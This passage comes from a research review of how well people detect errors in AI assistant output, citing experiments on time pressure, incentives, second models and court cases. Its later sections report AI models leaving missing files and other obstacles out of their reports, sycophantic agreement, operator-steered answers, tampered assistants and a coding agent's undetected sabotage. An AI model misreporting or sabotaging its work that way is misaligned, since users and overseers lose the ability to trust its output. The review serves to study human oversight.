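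In the second of two experiments, with 316 people, those who saw the AI's recommendation from the start followed 41% of the faulty ones (including those for inferior medicines) without a timer and 59% with it. With the timer, they also took 41 seconds per alien instead of 76, but their accuracy score fell only from 77% to 74%. The score of people without AI fell from 66% to 51%. The AI kept hurried people's accuracy up, so an employer who looked only at overall accuracy would not have noticed that they were accepting more faulty advice.

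The first experiment, with 159 people, found no significant rise. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and people who had worked against the timer kept up their pace after it disappeared. If the same happens in offices, a rushed week could affect how people check AI answers in the calmer week that follows, though the experiment lasted only 20 minutes.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with predictions from an image-recognition system. For half of the images, they had a 10-second countdown.

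The researchers counted how often an expert started on the right side of a 25% threshold used for DNA tests, then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with time pressure and 19 of 280 without, or about 7% each. Those totals include the many assessments in which the AI was right, so the 7% understates how often experts followed the AI when it was wrong.

A threshold also hides smaller shifts. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's number) to 1 (adopting it), the weight experts gave that number rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, a statistically significant increase. In the 19 harmful cases, estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers describe this as more severe automation bias, but with so few cases and such varied errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

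Two further papers analyse the same 28 people, so they add detail but not independent confirmation. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) found that experts gave more weight to wrong advice that resembled their own mistaken estimate. This preference seemed weaker under time pressure, perhaps because hurried experts relied on the AI whether or not it agreed with them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that more experienced experts, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less.

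The table shows how often people went along with faulty advice. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Experiment | Measure | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, first experiment | Followed faulty advice shown at once | 51% | 56% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Followed faulty advice shown at once | 41% | 59%* |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Agreed with faulty advice shown after a first answer | 36% | 44% |
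| Rosbach and colleagues | Gave up a right verdict for wrong advice (share of all assessments) | 7% | 7% |
| Shaw and Nave, second experiment | Followed wrong advice after asking for it | 74.6% | 72.3% |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how people got the advice. In the alien puzzles, the recommendation was already on the screen, so accepting it saved time. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat, type a question and read the reply within 30 seconds, so consulting the AI also took time. They also followed about three-quarters of the wrong advice without a time limit, which left less room for an increase. The pathologists had already formed a view of each image. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which giving people less time to reconsider their own answer after seeing the AI's usually made them rely on the AI less, perhaps because keeping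 their first answer was quickest.

If this explanation is right, a deadline pushes people towards whichever answer is easiest to submit. An analyst who has no estimate of their own and finds a suggestion already in the document would be pushed towards the AI's answer, while someone who wrote the paragraph first and asked the assistant to review it would be pushed towards their own. No experiment has varied both the type of deadline and the way people get the advice, so this remains a guess.

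### Hurrying more than necessary

Haduong and Smith compared how time pressure and financial pressure affected the same people as they judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the ordinary rounds, participants earned $0.50 for each correct verdict. In the timed rounds, they earned it only if they decided within 30 seconds. In the rounds with financial pressure, they also lost $0.80 for each wrong verdict. The AI's advice was right half the time, and some participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a paragraph from ChatGPT.

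People in the timed rounds took about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 in the ordinary rounds, and left a third of the available time unused. A lack of time doesn't explain why they rushed, because their normal pace would, on average, have met the limit. Haduong and Smith attribute the rushing to anxiety about missing the deadline.

Among people who saw ChatGPT's explanations, time pressure significantly lowered both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, meaning that they switched to right advice less often and to wrong advice more often. They seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. One participant said of the timed rounds, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it," but the averages don't fit that account well. If people had just accepted more advice, right or wrong, relative AI reliance would have risen.

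The task probably contributed to this. People normally identify about 55% of such reviews correctly, little better than guessing, so participants knew almost nothing they could use to check the AI's advice. ChatGPT's explanations did not help much, because the researchers had asked it to justify whichever verdict the classifier gave.

### Rewards and feedback

If people skip checks because a wrong answer has few consequences for them, they should check more when the consequences are greater. Shaw and Nave tested this in their third experiment, with 450 people on Prolific. One group earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The other group got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

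| Measure | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the puzzle when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

(The first two rows cover only puzzles for which people opened the chat.)

The result is unusually good because people rejected twice as much wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, whereas many measures in earlier experiments made people more cautious about both. But when participants asked for an answer and it was wrong, they still followed it nearly 58% of the time, even with money at stake and regular reminders that some of the answers were wrong.

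People with the bonus and feedback also solved about 22 percentage points more of the puzzles without AI, so they were probably trying harder in general, not only at checking. Their higher scores without AI also had further to fall when its advice was wrong. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered their scores by about 19 points and the other group's by about 12, although each person did only one puzzle alone and this difference could be due to chance.

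Shaw and Nave gave the bonus and the feedback together, so nobody can tell which one worked. This matters at work because an employer can offer a bonus for accuracy more easily than immediate feedback. A participant who followed the AI and then read "incorrect" learned within seconds that the AI made mistakes, whereas an analyst who puts a wrong market figure into a slide may not find out for months, if at all.

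Haduong and Smith's experiment suggests that money alone may not be enough to make people check AI advice better. The threat of a loss raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong verdict from $0.50 to $1.30. People then spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the AI's advice, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. They abandoned right answers to follow wrong advice somewhat more often, both when they saw no explanation and when they saw one from ChatGPT.

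The two results are compatible because extra effort helps with a puzzle that people can solve by thinking, but not with a hotel review that gives them almost no evidence to judge by. A reward can raise the catch rate by getting people to check more answers, but it can't raise their detection rate above what the evidence allows. An analyst who would lose a bonus over a wrong heat pump figure still needs access to the industry report to check it.

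### A deadline with real work

There is little non-experimental evidence. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* covers a 28-hour hackathon in central Europe in September 2025, with 90 participants in ten teams. The researchers interviewed four people from different teams, and all four said they checked or reworked AI output before using it.

One student normally asks the AI for small pieces of code, to understand each one before adding it to the project. Because of the hackathon deadline, the student let it write bigger chunks, and later worried about not being able to explain every part. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, a software engineer from another team said they still went through generated code line by line, and that team also compared the answers of two AI models.

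The student's account fits a shorter check better than no check at all. Someone who reviews a large block of code in the time they would spend on a small one gives each line less attention, but would still honestly report having checked it. A survey of whether people check AI output would not detect this change.

Four volunteers are too few to show how common this was, and the interviews did not test whether the code contained errors. The judges scored teams partly on skilful use of AI, which may have encouraged participants to describe themselves as careful.

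### When several people share the work

Working in a team can make people less likely to check AI answers, but it can also make them more likely to, because they may have to explain their work to teammates. None of the four hackathon teams had rules about AI, but one participant described group pressure not to let the AI write all the code, because team members still had to understand it. Another felt that anyone who suggests something has to be able to explain it and take responsibility for it, even if it came from an AI.

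People working in a team can also assume that someone else will do the checking, as a few workers in the survey by Lee and colleagues did. In the earlier cost-benefit example, a second check of the same figure was worth less than it cost, so an analyst who believes a colleague has already checked it has good reason not to repeat the work. But if the colleague believes the same about the analyst, the figure may go unchecked.

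Suppose a draft passes from an analyst to an editor and then to a manager, and each finds 60% of the errors in the claims they check. If only the analyst checks, and checks everything, 40% of the errors get through. If all three check everything and their misses are unrelated, about 6% get through (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But if each relies on the others and checks only one claim in five at random, each catches 12% of the errors that reach them, and 68% get through. If each checks less than about 44% of the claims, the three together catch fewer errors than one person who knows the job is theirs and checks everything.

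In practice the three would do worse than this, because people who read the same fluent draft tend to overlook the same things. The calculation also leaves out how responsibility affects the quality of a decision, and that effect may not always be good. Haduong and Smith describe a survey of managers by Gazit and colleagues in which the pressure of responsibility led to less appropriate reliance on AI. The survey relied on managers' own accounts of their behaviour. Shaw and Nave list personal accountability among the influences that researchers have yet to test in experiments like theirs.

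Dividing the claims avoids some of the problem. If the analyst, the editor and the manager are each assigned a specific third of the figures, they cover the whole draft together, and each spends a third of the time one person would need. About 40% of the errors would still get through, as with a single careful checker, but nobody could assume that a particular figure was someone else's job. Each of them might also be able to finish a smaller share before the deadline.

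## How often checking finds ordinary errors

An analyst with enough time and a clear share of the work can still look at an error and miss it. The earlier examples assume that a check finds 60% of errors, to keep the arithmetic simple. In experiments with language models, people have caught from about 20% to about 80% of errors, depending largely on the evidence they had.

Databox (2026), which sells business analytics software, asked business users how they verify AI answers, and many named more than one method. The table shows the results and which errors each kind of check can and can't find.

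| Check | Can find | Usually misses | Business users (Databox) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | Contradictions, implausible claims | Plausible false details | 32% (a rough mental check) |
| Asking the same assistant again | Answers that change from one try to the next | Errors the assistant repeats | 15% |
| Opening the cited source | Misquoted, unsupported or invented claims | Errors in the source itself | n/a |
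| Searching independently | Claims that better sources contradict | Errors that many websites repeat | n/a |
| Asking a second model | Errors that only the first model makes | Errors that both models make | 37% |
| Recalculating or running a test | Wrong sums, broken code | Wrong inputs, cases nobody tested | 23% |

Another 30% compared the answer with a number they already trusted, 29% asked a colleague, and 14% did nothing they would call verifying. Databox counts only the 23% who recalculated from source data as having really verified the answer. That is too strict, because an analyst who knows that the heat pump market was worth €3.6 billion the year before has good reason to reject an answer of €42 billion, and a colleague who covers the sector may know the right figure.

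Rereading takes the least effort of these checks, but it is among the least effective. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who had only the AI's explanation caught about half as many wrong entries as people who saw passages from the source article.

### Asking the same assistant again

A user who doubts an answer can ask the assistant for its reasons, point out a problem or ask the question again. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these methods work when the assistant knows more about the subject than the user.

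In the first of two experiments, 192 people on Prolific each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone and got 55% right. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, for as long as they liked, and gave a final answer. They took about seven minutes per question and had no outside sources. The researchers had taught them interrogation techniques, such as asking for specific facts first and presenting each option as a separate true-or-false question.

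Each participant answered four questions. The AI had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly, so a participant who adopted those answers would have scored 75%. Participants scored significantly lower, at 71%.

Each person had one question that the AI had originally got wrong, which makes 192 in all. Participants reached the right answer to 72 of them (37.5%), but that overstates what questioning achieved:

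- In 40 cases, they drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from several replies.
- In 20 cases, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation.
- In 6 cases, they learned nothing useful and guessed correctly.
- In 4 cases, they seem to have chosen the opposite of the answer they meant to give.
- In the other 2, one person used an outside source and one already knew the answer.

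Questioning therefore exposed the error in about 21% of the 192 cases. The overall score also implies that participants ended up with the wrong answer to about 100 of the 576 questions the AI had originally got right, so they lost more right answers than they gained.

Half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the planned analysis found no significant benefit. An unplanned analysis found that people who had read both arguments did significantly better on the questions the AI got wrong, with no matching loss on the others. Their probability estimates were less accurate overall, because people who trusted the AI more were usually right to do so. An analyst could similarly ask the assistant for the best argument that €4.2 billion is too high, though the evidence for doing so is weak.

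Recchia and colleagues had expected better results because in an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model scored higher than the model alone or people alone. They reanalysed those conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6). They suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy can raise scores without anyone spotting a mistake, but it stops working once the model can answer every question the user can. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the extra messages may not have caused the wrong answers.

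Running the prompt again tests whether an answer is stable. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 current models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but only 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. So for roughly one question in ten, these models could give both right and wrong answers. An analyst who gets €4.2 billion the first time and €3.9 billion the second knows that the figure needs a proper check. But most first answers were right, so most such changes would cast doubt on a correct answer. Rerunning the prompt also doesn't reveal an error that the assistant makes every time.

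### Twenty minutes of online research

People in the second experiment had much better conditions. It was the main experiment in the version of the paper that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) published at AAAI, an AI conference. They recruited 106 UK freelancers through Upwork, a website for contract work, and gave each 48 questions in the same four fields over several weeks. They paid $17.50 per question, or $840 for the full set.

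For each question, participants rated how likely each option was to be right, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and rated the options again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final rating. They knew that the AI's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Of the 48 answers, 36 were right. Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them test its answer.

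After about 16 hours of research each, participants with the list got 73% of the questions right and those without it got 74%. The difference could easily be due to chance. Someone who accepted every AI answer unread would have scored 75%.

Participants must have caught some errors, because not all of them accepted every answer, but they also rejected some correct answers. A person who corrected 4 of the 12 wrong answers and scored 74% overall would have rejected four or five right ones.

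Researching the AI's answers also made people more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less when the AI was wrong, so the evidence had some effect, but their confidence should have fallen. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. An explanation of a legal rule contains many claims, most of them true even when the conclusion is false. Participants could confirm several of the true claims and feel that they had confirmed the answer. One participant who had been given a wrong answer wrote that they had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

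Finding no contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one. Participants had no expertise in surgery or contract law, and the researchers had reworded the questions so that nobody could find the answers by pasting the questions into a search engine. The AI's list of questions was little help, because for wrong answers, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

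Bias may not be the whole explanation, because all the wrong answers came from 12 questions, and whatever caused GPT-4's errors on those may also have misled people who read about the same subjects online. The last 39 participants could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

A group of ten people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers. They also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, but another two scored 50% and 58%. Because the group was small and not randomly assigned, it can't show that people research better when they don't know the AI's answer. But it suggests an easy precaution, which is to search for the figure before reading the assistant's.

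Both experiments used models from 2023 that were wrong on a quarter of the questions. Current models would get more of them right, but someone who can't judge an answer about surgery would have just as much trouble spotting the remaining errors. An analyst checking a market figure has an easier task, because they can look it up in the relevant report.

### What academics do when they check

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed people checking answers they needed for their own work. The 16 participants (11 PhD students and five postdoctoral researchers) each spent half an hour on a task they had already planned to do with an AI assistant, such as finding papers or summarising one. Most used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and others used Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity. Participants thought aloud as they worked and then answered questions. The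 researchers did not tell them beforehand that the study was about verification.

Participants often checked an answer when something in it clashed with what they knew. One noticed that the assistant had merged two items from a list in the original paper. Others grew suspicious when a summary didn't sound like the original paper or contained a bold claim without a reference. People new to a topic had less to compare the answer with and often didn't check it.

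Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, a thesis or other research. That saves effort on material they never use, but they may have forgotten their doubts by the time they return to it. A successful check could also lead participants to stop checking too early. One participant suspected that the assistant had made up a quotation, found it in the source paper, and then accepted the next two quotations without checking them.

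People most often tested a claim by opening its source, but they ran into several problems. Some links led to missing or unrelated pages. One participant asked three times for sources on a new research area and received invented references in perfect academic format. Another discarded a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review, a kind of paper they didn't want. People who searched a document for the assistant's wording sometimes found nothing because the assistant had paraphrased. One searched for "mind perception theory" and found the passage only after dropping "theory".

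These difficulties matter because citations often don't support the answer they accompany. Sohn (2025) cites an estimate that this is true of about 25% of ChatGPT's citations. If that rate applied to the analyst's assistant, 5 of every 20 links would lead to a page that didn't support the figure. The analyst should catch most of those by opening the page and reading the right part. Irons and colleagues' participants, who had the full article, detected far more errors than people questioning an assistant did, though the tasks were different.

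Searching elsewhere avoids relying on a bad link, but the search results can also be wrong. In Silverchair's *Five things researcher interviews taught us about AI and trust*, a researcher described looking up a suspect citation and finding that search engines' AI summaries presented nonexistent papers as real. Someone who reads only the summary is relying on another language model, perhaps without realising it. Searching reliably exposes an invented paper only if the person insists on seeing the paper itself.

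People don't always correct the errors they find. Six of the 16 academics noticed inaccuracies and accepted them anyway. One saw that the assistant had named the wrong version of an AI model but decided it made no difference to the task.

Visani Scozzi and colleagues give no detection rate because they did not mark every answer for errors and so could not count the errors participants missed. Thinking aloud also revealed few of the participants' quick decisions not to check.

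### Asking a second model

A second AI model is an appealing way to check an answer because it responds in seconds and can work without access to the first model's answer. It helps less when the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose the first and second models each get 10 of the analyst's 100 figures wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model will also be wrong on about 10% of the figures the first got wrong, which is one figure. They may give different wrong answers for it, so the models will agree on about one wrong answer at most. If the second model instead repeats 60% of the first model's errors, they will agree on six wrong answers.

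| Result | Independent errors | 60% of errors repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the same wrong figure | At most 1 | 6 |
| They disagree and the first is wrong | At least 9 | 4 |
| They disagree and the first is right | 9 | 4 |

(The second column assumes that the second model is right about the first model's other four errors.)

In both cases, disagreement helps the analyst find errors. With 60% of errors repeated, the models disagree on 8 figures and the first is wrong on 4 of them, whereas 8 figures picked at random would include fewer than one error on average. Agreement is much less informative. The models agree on the other 92 figures, and 6 of those (6.5%) are wrong. The chance of error was 10% before the analyst asked the second model, so agreement removes only about a third of the risk. With independent errors, agreement would have reduced the chance of error to about 1%.

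Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a second model may repeat a smaller share of the first model's errors. If the first model got 10 figures wrong, and the second got 5 of those wrong too and matched the first on 60% of the 5, the two would agree on 3 wrong figures.

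The same study found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Asking a second leading assistant may therefore be a less independent check than it seems. Two assistants that search the web can also find the same mistaken press release.

People treat agreement between AI tools as support for an answer. One academic in the think-aloud study compared Gemini's answer with ChatGPT's and remarked that "we have some common answer". In Databox's survey, asking a different AI was the most common check, at 37%. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the same practice among UK business leaders surveyed by the research company GWI.

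The practice appears less common among people who use AI for their own legal problems. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 153 accounts posted on Reddit between January 2023 and January 2026. Fifteen of the writers (9.8%) had compared several models, and one described making them "argue with each other". In total, 17.3% reported checking the advice independently, whether by comparing models or by consulting a professional or an authoritative source. In 30 discussions (19.6%), counted separately, the writer asked other Reddit users to assess the advice while it could still affect what the writer did. Others may have checked without mentioning it, so these shares are minimums.

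The analyst can give a second model the industry report and ask whether the report supports the €4.2 billion figure, rather than just repeating the original question. The second model then has evidence that doesn't depend on the first model's answer. It can still misread the report, but the analyst can ask for the exact passage and read it.

Finding unknown errors in a long document is harder. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 83 published papers that contained 91 known errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. No model found much more than a fifth of them. Newer models would probably find more, but the result suggests that a document may still contain serious errors even when a second model finds none.

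### Recalculating and running a test

If an assistant adds up a column wrongly, recalculating it in a spreadsheet will give a different total, however convincing the assistant's explanation was. One of the academics didn't trust ChatGPT's arithmetic in an example illustrating a formula, so they recalculated it in a programming tool.

Recalculating can show that the assistant's growth rate doesn't fit its two market sizes, but not which of the three numbers is wrong. If the assistant took all three from a report on the wrong market, such as residential heat pumps, the numbers may be consistent with each other, and the calculation won't reveal the mistake. Recalculating from the original data is therefore a stronger check than recalculating from the figures in the answer.

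Running code also misses some errors. A crash is obvious, but a program that counts returned products as sales may run without an error message. The doctoral student in Viana and colleagues' interviews noticed faulty code only because the graph stayed the same with new data. A useful test needs a result that the user can predict independently, such as a total that should double when every sale doubles.

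None of these studies measures how many AI errors office workers catch by recalculating. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments suggest that people often skip even an easy calculation. If workers catch few errors this way, it may therefore be more because they seldom recalculate than because recalculating works poorly.

### Errors that reached courts and boards

Court cases provide the best-documented examples of errors that nobody caught in time. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, lawyers in New York filed a brief in 2023 that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The lawyer who had done the research asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. When he looked for one of the decisions and couldn't find it, he assumed it was unpublished or hard to access. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

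The lawyer had asked the AI that invented the case to confirm it was real. When a search didn't find the case, he explained away the one result that should have stopped him. Searching for a case is one of the simplest checks, but it works only if the person accepts that a case they can't find may not exist.

Blanchard and colleagues' database listed 1,434 cases by mid-May 2026, but that count can't be turned into a detection rate, because nobody knows how many invented citations people removed before filing. If AI had put invented citations into 2,000 sets of documents, 1,434 cases would mean that people missed them in most sets. If the total were 100,000, people would have missed them in fewer than 2%. Either share could be higher, because the judge and the opposing side may not have noticed every case.

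A case on the list also doesn't show whether the person never looked up the citation or looked it up and drew the wrong conclusion. The total can rise even if people are checking more carefully, because more people use AI, judges have become more alert or the database's compilers have found more cases. Invented citations are also unusually easy to prove. It is harder for a court to notice that the assistant has misread a real decision, so those errors are probably less likely to end up on a list.

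Business surveys also don't show how often checking finds errors. In *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, Gaetano (2026) reports that 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or an external audience. In the GWI survey, 56% of UK business leaders had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Both figures show that people miss some errors before the work is used. But a company that let through one error in 10,000 answers would count the same as one that let through hundreds, and a company that never audits its AI work would have no audit findings to report.

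### Rare errors

As assistants improve, the people checking them will see fewer mistakes. On the easy questions in Kelly and colleagues' test, the best models were wrong on 2% to 4% of single tries. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the rate on ordinary easy questions could be lower. Office work also includes much harder questions, and the error rate on those could be higher.

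Errors are harder to find when they are rare, even if they look the same. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did, because people who seldom find anything learn to give up sooner.

Reading a market summary is different from scanning a picture, and nobody has shown that detection falls by the same amount. A better assistant can still reduce the number of errors that reach the client, even if the analyst finds a smaller share of them. Suppose an assistant gets 100 of 1,000 figures wrong, and the analyst checks them all and finds 60% of the errors, so 40 reach the client. If a new assistant gets 10 wrong and the analyst finds only 40% of those, 6 reach the client.

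The danger is greater when the few remaining errors are serious, or when an employer assumes that staff still catch errors at the rate they did when errors were common. Airport security services address a similar problem by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they miss. An employer could likewise plant a few known errors in AI drafts, as long as someone removed any that staff missed. This would measure the detection rate directly, which court records and surveys cannot do.

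Knowing where errors are likely also helps. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test. If the analyst's assistant read some of its figures off charts, it's probably better to check those before the figures it copied from text. The test doesn't show how errors are distributed in market research, so a log of past mistakes would be a better guide where one exists.

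### Omissions

Most checks begin with something stated in the answer, such as a figure that the analyst compares with its source. When the answer leaves something out, the analyst has no statement to compare.

Suppose the analyst asks an assistant to add up heat pump sales from twelve national files. One file is missing, so the assistant adds up the other eleven without mentioning the gap, and the total leaves out a country. Rereading the answer, opening the links and redoing the sum would all seem to confirm it, because every number matches its source and the total is right for the eleven files used.

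Current assistants make omissions like this. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two of its tests, its new models left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. This happened even though the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI says that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

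A person has to compare an answer with what should be there to find an omission. One academic in the think-aloud study asked for papers on storytelling in the design of health projects. The first paragraph of the reply mentioned storytelling, which made the list look relevant, but the papers under it were about something else. The participant noticed only after a second unsatisfactory reply, and then had to reread the whole conversation to work out whether the prompt or the assistant was at fault. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this an "illusion of relevance", because an assistant that repeats the question at the start of its answer appears to have answered it.

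The analyst could write down the twelve countries before reading the answer, then tick off each one it covers. Asking the assistant which files it could not open is quicker and may reveal the problem, but it relies on the assistant to report what it left out the first time. A list of the files it read, taken from the software's log, would be better evidence.

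## How often checking finds manipulated answers

Most of the wrong answers discussed so far have been honest mistakes. A manipulated answer is one that a person, an operator or the model itself has shaped to mislead the user. Honest mistakes aren't chosen to look plausible, so some look odd, as 4 of the analyst's 10 wrong figures did in the earlier example. Someone who wants the analyst to use a wrong figure will pick one that looks normal, and an analyst who checks only odd-looking figures won't check it.

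A real source can also mislead. Suppose three industry reports put the heat pump market at €3.4 billion, €3.9 billion and €4.2 billion, and a manufacturer has arranged for the assistant to cite only the highest. The analyst opens the link, finds €4.2 billion there and reasonably concludes that the figure is sound. Opening the source would expose an invented figure, but here it makes a one-sided answer more convincing. Searching for other estimates would reveal the problem, but Recchia and colleagues found, with ordinary errors, that people tend to look for support for an answer they have already read.

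The analyst also has no particular reason to be suspicious. People are wary of an unexpected email from a stranger, but they chose the assistant and gave it the task themselves. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift from asking "Is this safe?" to asking "Is this done?"

Researchers can measure whether people checked a manipulated answer, whether the check found a fault, and whether they realised that the fault was deliberate. None of these guarantees the other two. An analyst who compares all three reports and corrects the figure avoids the harm without knowing that anyone intended it, so they will probably trust the assistant's next answer as much as before, even though the manufacturer may have influenced that one too. Another analyst might suspect manipulation from an answer's tone but use the figure without checking it.

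### Tampering, hidden aims and flattery

The best check depends on where the manipulation comes from:

- **Outside tampering.** Someone other than the user or the company running the assistant corrupts the material or tools it works with. A source or a second assistant that doesn't depend on the same material can expose this.
- **An operator's hidden aim.** The company running the assistant makes it favour a product or a view without telling users. Asking the assistant to justify its answer helps little, because the company controls the justification too.
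- **Flattery.** The assistant agrees with the user's own mistaken view, which researchers call sycophancy. Nobody has to intend this, because training a model to give answers that users like can produce it. A second assistant may agree as well if the user asks the same leading question.

With flattery there may be no intent to recognise, so the equivalent is noticing that the assistant agrees too readily.

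### Nine tasks with a compromised assistant

The largest of these studies to examine outside tampering at work is by Li and colleagues, published in February 2026. They gave 303 adults on Prolific three tasks each, from a set of nine that included choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report, answering email and comparing fares. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers had compromised it in every task. It gave a wrong result in some tasks, such as an inflated fare or a depression score that was too high, and leaked private information in others.

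The paper gives two figures for how many people noticed the manipulated answers. They count different things, but both are very low and come from the group that saw only a general notice at the start.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 8.6% | Answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked if they had noticed anything unusual or questionable |
| 2.7% | Also described the attack correctly |

Li and colleagues describe both rates as percentages of participants, but they appear to be percentages of completed tasks. The overall rate of 14.1% would be about 43 of the 303 participants, yet the researchers elsewhere compare 85 participants who noticed an attack with 218 who did not. The rates fit the number of tasks much better. In the group with the general notice, 8.6% is about 47 of 549 tasks, and the overall 14.1% is about 128 of 909. Based on the count of 85, about 28% of participants noticed something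 at least once, which is still low but much higher than 8.6%.

The 8.6% is a generous measure of detection because it includes people who were unsure and people who may have noticed some other flaw. The researchers also tampered with every task, so they could not measure how often people would call untampered output unusual. If that rate were 5%, more than half of the 8.6% could be false alarms.

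The 2.7% is a strict count, because a person can reject an inflated fare without knowing what caused it. Neither figure measures how many people went on to use the faulty output.

The study also doesn't show how often people checked. The researchers recorded what people did on screen, but they don't report how often anyone compared the output with the original documents. Before the tasks, 75.9% of participants said they often or always double-check what AI gives them. Those people noticed something in 8.26% of tasks, and the rest in 8.22%. Either people check less than they say, or their usual checks don't find tampering. Some of their comments suggest the second. One participant trusted the AI with the logic of its code and looked only for simple syntax errors. Another wrote, "I only checked the first few things if they matched," and trusted the rest.

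### Experts and sceptics

Participants with advanced IT or coding skills noticed something in 6.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. In one of the two coding tasks, the rates were 0.0% for the skilled participants and 8.1% for the others; in the second, they were 9.1% and 13.5%. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of the work but assume the process behind it is sound.

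The evidence that expertise makes people easier to deceive is weak. The researchers report no significance test for these comparisons, and the overall gap is about 14 of 207 tasks against 33 of 342, which could easily be chance. They also gave the coding tasks only to people with suitable backgrounds, so the comparison group for those tasks probably wasn't made up of novices. But the results give no sign that expertise protects people either. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), a study accepted at ICML, 94% of developers failed to detect sabotage by an AI coding agent.

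The 85 people who noticed something had initially trusted AI slightly less than the others (3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.96), and a larger share of them had run into problems with AI before (81%, compared with 65%). The trust result is shaky, because a separate analysis found that people with high and low initial trust noticed at almost the same rate.

Opinions formed during the task were more strongly associated with whether people noticed anything unusual. Those who thought the output did not match their expectations noticed something unusual in 24.3% of tasks, compared with 6.9% for the others. But they gave that rating after seeing the output, so it may mostly reflect that something looked wrong.

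### Warnings that interrupt

Li and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three warnings. One group saw a notice at the start, another saw a small reminder beside every answer, and the third saw an alert when output looked suspicious and had to acknowledge it before continuing. Only 24% of the first group noticed the warning, which fits the poor results for ordinary disclaimers. People noticed something wrong in 8.6% of tasks with the notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. They described the attack correctly in 2.7% of tasks with the notice and 17.2% with the alert.

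The difference between the reminder and the alert could be due to chance. The alert may also have raised the figures without improving anyone's judgement. It told people that something was suspicious, and the researchers then asked if they had noticed anything unusual. Even so, people who saw the alert noticed nothing unusual in three-quarters of tasks.

The alert worked much better on some tasks than on others:

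| Task | Noticed something, notice at the start | Noticed something, interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Comparing transport | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

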